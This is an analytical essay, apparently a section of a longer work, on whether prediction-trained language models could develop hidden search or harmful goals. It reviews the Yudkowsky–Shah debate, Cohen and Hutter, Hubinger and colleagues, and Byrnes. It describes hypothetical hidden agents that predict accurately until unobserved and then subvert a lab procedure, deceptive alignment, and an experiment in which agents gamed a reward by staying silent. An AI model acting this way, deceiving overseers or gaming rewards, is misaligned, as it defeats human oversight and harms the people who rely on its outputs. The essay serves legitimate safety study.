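An older example comes from a chess network, which does not predict human text. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the separate search the program normally runs. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity on the square of that future move disrupted the network's choice of current move unusually strongly. Here the network looks ahead within a single pass through its layers, but only along one line, and the study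 doesn't show it comparing many alternatives. Leela also learned from games in which the full program searched, so its training rewarded look-ahead much more directly than training on internet text does.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied silent reasoning more generally in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report, control and use in flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. For each word, their method finds the pattern of activity that makes the model likely to say that word later. They can then see which of these patterns are active at each layer, including patterns for words that the model never writes.

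*别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭* (Max, 2026), a Chinese news account, describes several of the experiments. In one, Claude silently chose a sport, and the pattern for "soccer" was the strongest. The researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", and Claude then said it had been thinking of rugby. In another, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. "Nine" appeared at one layer and "seven" a few layers later.

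The arithmetic result shows that a network can use an intermediate value without writing it down. A search would need this ability, but two steps of arithmetic involve no choice between candidates, so the result isn't evidence of search. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that these patterns emerged during training without anyone designing them, though that training included reinforcement learning as well as prediction.

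These cases are far shorter than the hour of original research in Taylor's argument. Researchers could have missed longer searches, because their methods are imprecise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise corrupts the readings of the original method for finding silent words, and they offer a version that reveals intermediate steps more reliably. Both versions give readings as words, so they might miss a search over candidates that don't correspond to words.

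Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes a full account of a network's mechanisms its main aim. Lindsey describes a shift towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and the team does not yet consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that they can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. If he is right, looking for longer plans inside networks may become much easier, though knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to show whether thousands of them together carry out a plan.

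### The 2021 forecast

Yudkowsky's argument is about what a network must contain if it predicts new science well, but he did not expect the language models of the time to get that far. In the conversation with Shah, he forecast that plain stacks of transformer layers, the design behind GPT models, would not learn from online text to reason about engineering as well as a smart human before the world ended. In his scenario, people experiment with descendants of GPT-4 but never get them to write out reasoning that leads to interesting new designs. Meanwhile, "Living Zero", an imagined successor to DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero that keeps learning throughout its life, gets steadily better at design.

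Yudkowsky reasoned that training improves a network by small adjustments, so it needs a path on which each small improvement helps. Mammals practise spatial reasoning, early humans chipped flint handaxes, and children play with Lego. People therefore learn the deep patterns of engineering from the world and use them when they read, while a text model has only the text. He had the same doubt about models that are also trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of their text. He was not certain that even a transformer the size of a galaxy would find the patterns. Shah said he would be quite surprised if finding them took a transformer that large, and especially surprised if no fairly simple text-only method, such as imitating a human who reasons well, could find them. He agreed that his own deliberately inefficient scheme would not be competitive.

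In November 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The result is in mathematics rather than engineering, but it is new, and the systems were developed from language models. Yudkowsky's scenario did not allow for such a result, and Shah's expectation was much closer to what happened on this point.

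Yudkowsky allowed that fairly small changes in architecture might produce a system that was no longer just a stack of transformers, even if its makers still called it GPT-5, and that his forecast might not apply to it. He added that such a system would have the same problems as Living Zero, because it would be learning the more powerful and dangerous kind of work. The leading companies don't publish the full architectures of their best models, so outsiders can't judge how far this exception covers them. Yudkowsky also didn't say in advance which changes would count, which makes the forecast difficult to refute.

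Changes in reinforcement learning give him a better defence. The kind he discussed in 2021 relied on people's opinions of a model's text. Companies now also reward models for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. A model trained this way learns by trying things and finding out whether they work, somewhat as the early toolmaker did. This training can also produce goal-directed reasoning directly, so the model doesn't have to discover it as a way of predicting people. The proofs of 2026 show that networks descended from text predictors can reason their way to important new results, but because of this added training, they are weak evidence that prediction alone would have taught the networks to do it.

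## Whether such search would be dangerous

Shah accepted that a network able to do science would search for good hypotheses, but scientists do this too, and they don't try to take over the world to do the best possible science. When Shah and Yudkowsky discussed this in 2021, Yudkowsky first answered, half jokingly, that most people aren't clever enough to have the option, and that societies with more engineering did take over large parts of the world. Shah replied that people who seek power through science have some further aim, and prediction is only a step towards it. Whether a network is dangerous therefore depends on its final goal, and Yudkowsky had not said what that would be or where it would come from.

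### Where a bad goal might come from

Yudkowsky then described two possibilities. In one, training happens to produce a capable agent inside the network, with an arbitrary goal unrelated to prediction. The agent works out that training is probably still adjusting the network, so it predicts well and waits. When an input suggests that nobody will check the answer, it gives a "prediction" that serves its own goal instead. It might predict thousands of chemistry papers accurately, then change one step when a real laboratory asks for a procedure.

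In the other scenario, the network starts with dozens of small drives that together produce good predictions on the training text, much as hunger and lust led our ancestors to have children without any wish to spread their genes. As the network grows, the drives merge into a single goal other than prediction, one the network could pursue by transforming the universe. From then on it would behave like the hidden agent, predicting well for as long as it expected its predictions to be checked.

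Shah granted that powerful search could cause a catastrophe if it had a bad goal, but asked why it would have one. He objected that Yudkowsky's answers tended to be circular, because they often described what a powerful search would do given a bad goal, such as removing the humans in its way. Shah could think of arguments that would fill this gap, for example that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good and that an AI with a bad goal might behave well until it could safely stop, but he didn't endorse them. He also saw a reason for hope, because a very capable AI would already have learned human concepts from its training text. He asked whether it would be so shocking if further training connected the AI's goals to the right concepts.

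Shah's objection applies especially to the hidden agent, because its goal is assumed to be arbitrary. The merging drives at least explain where a bad goal would come from, but Yudkowsky gave no reason to think the drives would merge this way rather than remain a collection of habits.

He tried to answer Shah in the written follow-up by arguing that training on a precise objective produces search aimed at whatever correlated with that objective in the training environment, given the system's ability at the time. If the search becomes powerful enough to work in very different circumstances, the system's ability carries over much further than its alignment with the objective. Like Soares, he used the example of human evolution, where the ability carried over far enough for humans to build Moon rockets.

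The analogy shows that an optimization process can produce a capable mind that doesn't pursue the objective it was optimized for. But it is a single case, and natural selection differs from next-token training in ways that could matter. Natural selection affects a brain only through genes, while training adjusts the network's parameters directly after every batch of text. Training therefore has more chances to correct a drive that leads to bad predictions, but only on the kinds of text it includes. Yudkowsky worries about a drive that leads to good predictions on all of that text but conflicts with accurate prediction elsewhere, because training would not correct it.

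The follow-up also argues that human feedback contains systematic errors. Suppose people rate descriptions of events as good or bad, and training rewards an AI for high ratings. The ratings reflect human biases, such as treating losses differently from equal gains. An AI that learned exactly what produces the ratings would learn that it could raise them by deceiving the raters or seizing control of the rating system. Yudkowsky concludes that even a perfect match between the AI's goal and the training objective would be fatal. But a pure predictor isn't trained on ratings, and it predicts correctly when it reproduces a person's biases, so the argument gives no reason to fear a base model. It does apply to finished assistants, whose training includes ratings.

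### A planner that doesn't know it is on Earth

Cohen and Hutter try to show that even a goal-directed routine inside an imitation learner would have neither the beliefs nor the opportunity needed to do harm. They attribute two of the arguments they reject to Yudkowsky, citing the 2008 post for the Attention Director Argument and the 2023 tweet for the Rational Subroutine Argument. Their paper does not discuss the merging drives.

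The Attention Director Argument, like Taylor's, starts with a predictor that has to choose which thoughts to think, and so contains a routine that aims at an accurate prediction. According to the argument, most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, and the routine will notice this and try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, so world conquest is an unpromising way to achieve it. Their main reply concerns what the routine would take its actions to be. Suppose it is choosing whether to spend effort on a comet's orbit or on the astronomer's writing style. In the simpler model of its situation, the choice changes a calculation that produces a prediction, and nothing after that matters. In the more complicated model, the choice changes the electrical state of a particular computer on Earth,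 which might affect the world in other ways, such as by giving off radio signals.

An internal search routine could model its choices as affecting only the calculation, or as also affecting the outside world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers work hard to make computers calculate without side effects, and so the routine's choices will never have visibly affected anything else. If the routine favors the simpler of two models that fit equally well, it will treat its choices as affecting only the calculation. It then has no reason to look for a way to affect the outside world, so it is unlikely to discover one.

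Cohen and Hutter answer the obvious objection that the routine must know a great deal about Earth, including the computer, to predict people. They reply that a model used for choosing must also give the results of actions the routine won't take. A complete description of Earth includes only one calculation by the computer, the one it actually performs. To compare options, the routine would need a further rule linking each option to a change in the computer's memory. The laws of physics don't supply this rule, so it makes the worldly model more complicated however well the routine understands Earth.

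This is a good argument about an ideal reasoner with a strong preference for simplicity. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the loss. Yudkowsky told Shah that it memorizes more than natural selection does and is less biased towards simple explanations. If he is right, the simpler model has less of an advantage. Cohen and Hutter give a second reason, which doesn't depend on simplicity. If a routine's only use is to improve the next prediction, modelling the later effects of its choices would be wasted effort. But some of the knowledge needed for that modelling could be useful for other reasons. Text on the internet describes language models, their training and the computers they run on, so a network that predicts such text well will contain a lot of information about its own situation. It would still have to apply that information to its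 own choices, and training on prediction doesn't obviously reward this.

### Planning without acting

According to the tweet, whatever can simulate human planning can plan. The Rational Subroutine Argument adds the conclusion that the planner will discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor only needs to plan as humans do, fairly well and a bit lazily. They also point out that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account, the routine returns a list of keystrokes but does not carry them out. The one exception is a routine whose available actions are to write values into the memory of the machine it runs on, because producing that plan would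 also carry it out. No human plans with such actions, so imitating humans does not require the network to run the routine that way.

The distinction between computing a plan and carrying it out is sound, but it offers less protection once people connect a model's output to email and bank accounts, as they do with AI agents. Yudkowsky also thinks that leaving the execution to humans adds little safety if the plan is powerful enough to change the world. Shah eventually took him to mean that a superintelligence with bad goals would choose a plan that convinced its readers and still served those goals. This again assumes the bad goals, since a system that faithfully imitates a decent person would produce a decent person's plan.

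Much then depends on what the imitated people would do with unprecedented power, which we can't determine from history. Many people want wealth and power, so Cohen and Hutter's short positive argument is less reassuring about tyranny than about extinction. An operator could also run a million copies of a faithful imitation at high speed. No demonstration shows how a person behaves in that position, so the imitator would have to extrapolate.

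### Whether training would remove a hidden agent

Cohen and Hutter take the Deceptive Alignment Argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and four co-authors, which describes an agent much like Yudkowsky's hidden one. They note that Hubinger and his co-authors claim only that such an agent might arise, and that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter then make two objections to applying the argument to imitation.

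The agent needs to believe that it will still exist after the next adjustment to the network, and that its present behaviour affects what it can do later. A routine that only improves the current prediction doesn't need these beliefs, and it has no information about whether anything will exist after the calculation ends.

The other objection is that training would gradually eliminate the agent. To predict well during training, the network must have some part that works out what a human would do. The agent's only useful contribution is then to approve that part's output every time, which requires no computation. The agent's parameters would reduce the loss more if they did something else, such as spotting exceptions, so training will tend to repurpose them. The agent can't prevent this by withholding approval, because that makes the predictions worse and training would then change it anyway.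 Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and is harder to make when the agent and the imitating part share parameters.

Yudkowsky described this shared case to Shah. In it, the search does the scientific work that makes the predictions good, so training would preserve the search because removing it would increase the loss. Cohen and Hutter reply that even with shared parameters, training would erode any part of the computation that determines whether the model imitates at all, just as a network trained on images and sound will lose its skill with sound if training continues with images alone. This seems plausible for a separate test of whether anyone is watching. It is a much weaker reply to concerns about drives that are themselves useful for prediction, since those don't need to affect whether the model imitates until circumstances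 change.

### Predicting the wrong author

A predictor could also be dangerous without having any goal of its own. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, are more hopeful about predictors than Yudkowsky and more worried than Cohen and Hutter. They treat a language model as a model of the world whose data comes through a "camera", meaning the whole process by which people write text and companies collect it. A user steers the model by supplying an observation. For example, given a record of a researcher starting a project, the model might predict the write-up a year later, which requires working out what the researcher did in between.

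The model outputs the continuation it predicts is most likely, and the likely author may not be human. A request for a brilliant paper dated ten years from now may produce a prediction of what an AI would write, and if the model predicts that AIs of that time will have bad goals, it will imitate one of them. This can be a problem even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, and who probably shouldn't be trusted either.

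Cohen and Hutter consider a related case, in which an imitator continues a story about an AI that conquers the world. They argue that the imitated plan would fail because the human author doesn't know how to conquer the world. This argument works as long as humans write the text. It is less convincing for a model that also learns from text written by capable AIs, or that expects such text to exist.

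Hubinger and colleagues say that if people know only that a model was trained on prediction, they cannot safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. Their hope for safety depends on the model being short-sighted, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never makes one worse to make later ones easier. They think training is more likely to produce this goal than most others because prediction is a simple objective. They consider using such a model with carefully chosen inputs the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

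### A guarantee for imitation

In theory, an imitator can be given stronger protection, but it must sometimes ask the human for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator that learns while acting in a world that never resets. It keeps many models of the human demonstrator and weights them by how well they explain the demonstrator's past choices. At each step, it takes the most credible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. For example, if three models of a driver give braking a probability of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, and accelerating the rest, the imitator brakes with probability 0.4, accelerates with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.3.

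If the correct model is among the credible ones, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A model with a hidden agent in it can then make the imitator ask for help more often, but it can't raise the probability of a harmful action above the probability the correct model gives it. The paper proves that the correct model very probably stays in the credible set, that requests for help become rarer over time, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely.

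The theorem's numerical bounds are much weaker than a description in words suggests. It shows that the cubed probabilities of asking for help, summed over all steps, have an expected total of at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12). Here w is the weight the imitator initially gives the correct model, α is the threshold for taking a model seriously, and |A| is the number of possible actions. With ten actions, w at one in a thousand and α at one in 100,000, the bound is about 2 × 10²⁰, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait without violating it. With the same values, the bound on bad events is uninformative unless their probability under the demonstrator is below about one in 10^2,700,000. The imitator can do far better in practice. In a simulation of a travel agent recommending restaurants, with about half a million candidate models, it asked for help about 487 times in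 32,768 steps, and no client left.

The proof also assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. No current language model works this way, and nobody knows how to build a practical version at scale. The result still shows that safe imitation is a coherent goal, and that reaching it may require a learning method other than ordinary next-token prediction.

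### What reinforcement learning does to an imitator

The penalty that keeps finished models close to their base models may not preserve the safety of imitation. Gillen, an alignment researcher, once told an audience that small amounts of further training would leave a model close to a safe simulator, but has since written that this was wrong.

Cohen and colleagues studied this hope in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence the new system's behaviour gives, on average, that the base model didn't produce it. Keeping the new system close to a base model that imitates a person doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the person. Suppose a trusted person never does some terrible thing, but slight uncertainty leads the base model to give it a probability of 1%. The base model is still a good imitation,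 with a divergence of only about 0.01 from the person. A new system that matches the base model, and so also does the terrible thing 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem is about situations that have never occurred before. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions about everything so far but predicts reward-maximizing behaviour after some new event. The data can't provide evidence against this switch, because the event hasn't happened. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first. An ordinary sample from the imitator would almost never show the switch, but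 reinforcement learning can seek it out with a total divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, the unit of divergence for natural logarithms. More human data doesn't change this divergence for a given event. It only makes simple new events rarer, and does so extremely slowly.

The preference for simplicity that kept Cohen and Hutter's routine harmless thus causes the problem in this case. The two results are compatible because the first is about pure imitation and the second is about an optimizer exploiting an imitator's uncertainty. Both become less certain if gradient descent lacks this preference.

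Cohen and colleagues also compared a base model, Mixtral-8x7B, with versions of it they had trained further. Each trained agent played a teacher talking to a student, whose lines came from the base model. The agent earned reward when a second program rated the student's replies as positive. Its divergence from the base model over a whole conversation could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats. An agent would diverge by about 10 nats if it always did something the base model would do in only one conversation out of 22,000.

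The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. They used most of their allowance to establish the silence and almost none to continue it. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. This is crude reward gaming, far from a plan to escape control. The experiment also left part of the theory untested, since the simplicity of silence didn't come from its high reward. But it shows that training can make a model's behaviour much worse within a limit that looks strict. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the base model with the imitator that asks for help, if someone can find a practical version.

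### Safe but too weak

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks pure imitation is fairly safe, but that its safety won't help for long. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), he explains that prediction training turns observations directly into behaviour, which doesn't happen in people. Somebody who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. A base model that has seen people write kindly will write kindly in similar contexts, without needing a motive. Kindness in human text usually isn't the first stage of a betrayal, so the model's kindness usually isn't either. Byrnes explicitly rejects Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view of predictors.

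In his account, the danger grows during later training. Human raters reward kind behaviour but can't tell whether the kindness would last or would end at the first good opportunity, so training on their ratings leaves the proportion of the two about the same. Training that rewards checkable results then reinforces whatever succeeds, including deception. He supports this last step with a general argument about reinforcement learning and with users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. This is weak evidence that the models' underlying motives have changed.

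He also argued that language models get nearly all their ability from imitation. In an example with invented numbers, a model's chance of proving a difficult theorem rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training to 0.1% after prediction training, and then to 30% after reinforcement learning. Prediction training accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten in that improvement. But reinforcement learning, which he considers dangerous, accounts for the rest, and it turns a model that almost always fails into a useful one.

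In his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he argues that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond what humans have written, and somebody will build superintelligence another way. In his view, developers could take the models further only by giving them powerful goal-directed search, which would make them ruthless unless somebody discovered how to prevent it. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make the kind of progress that human civilization has made, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks that only judging ideas by their consequences would work for so long. Meanwhile, the influence of the original human text would fade.

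A commenter replied that humans have made this progress without all becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts, and asked why a good enough imitator couldn't copy the whole process. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but can't copy how Joe learns and apply it to a subject missing from its training text. The VP ≠ VNP proofs later that year came from systems trained with extensive reinforcement learning, so they are consistent with the second half of his dilemma. They don't show that such systems are ruthless. That depends on whether human-like motives learned from the original text can survive the reinforcement learning.
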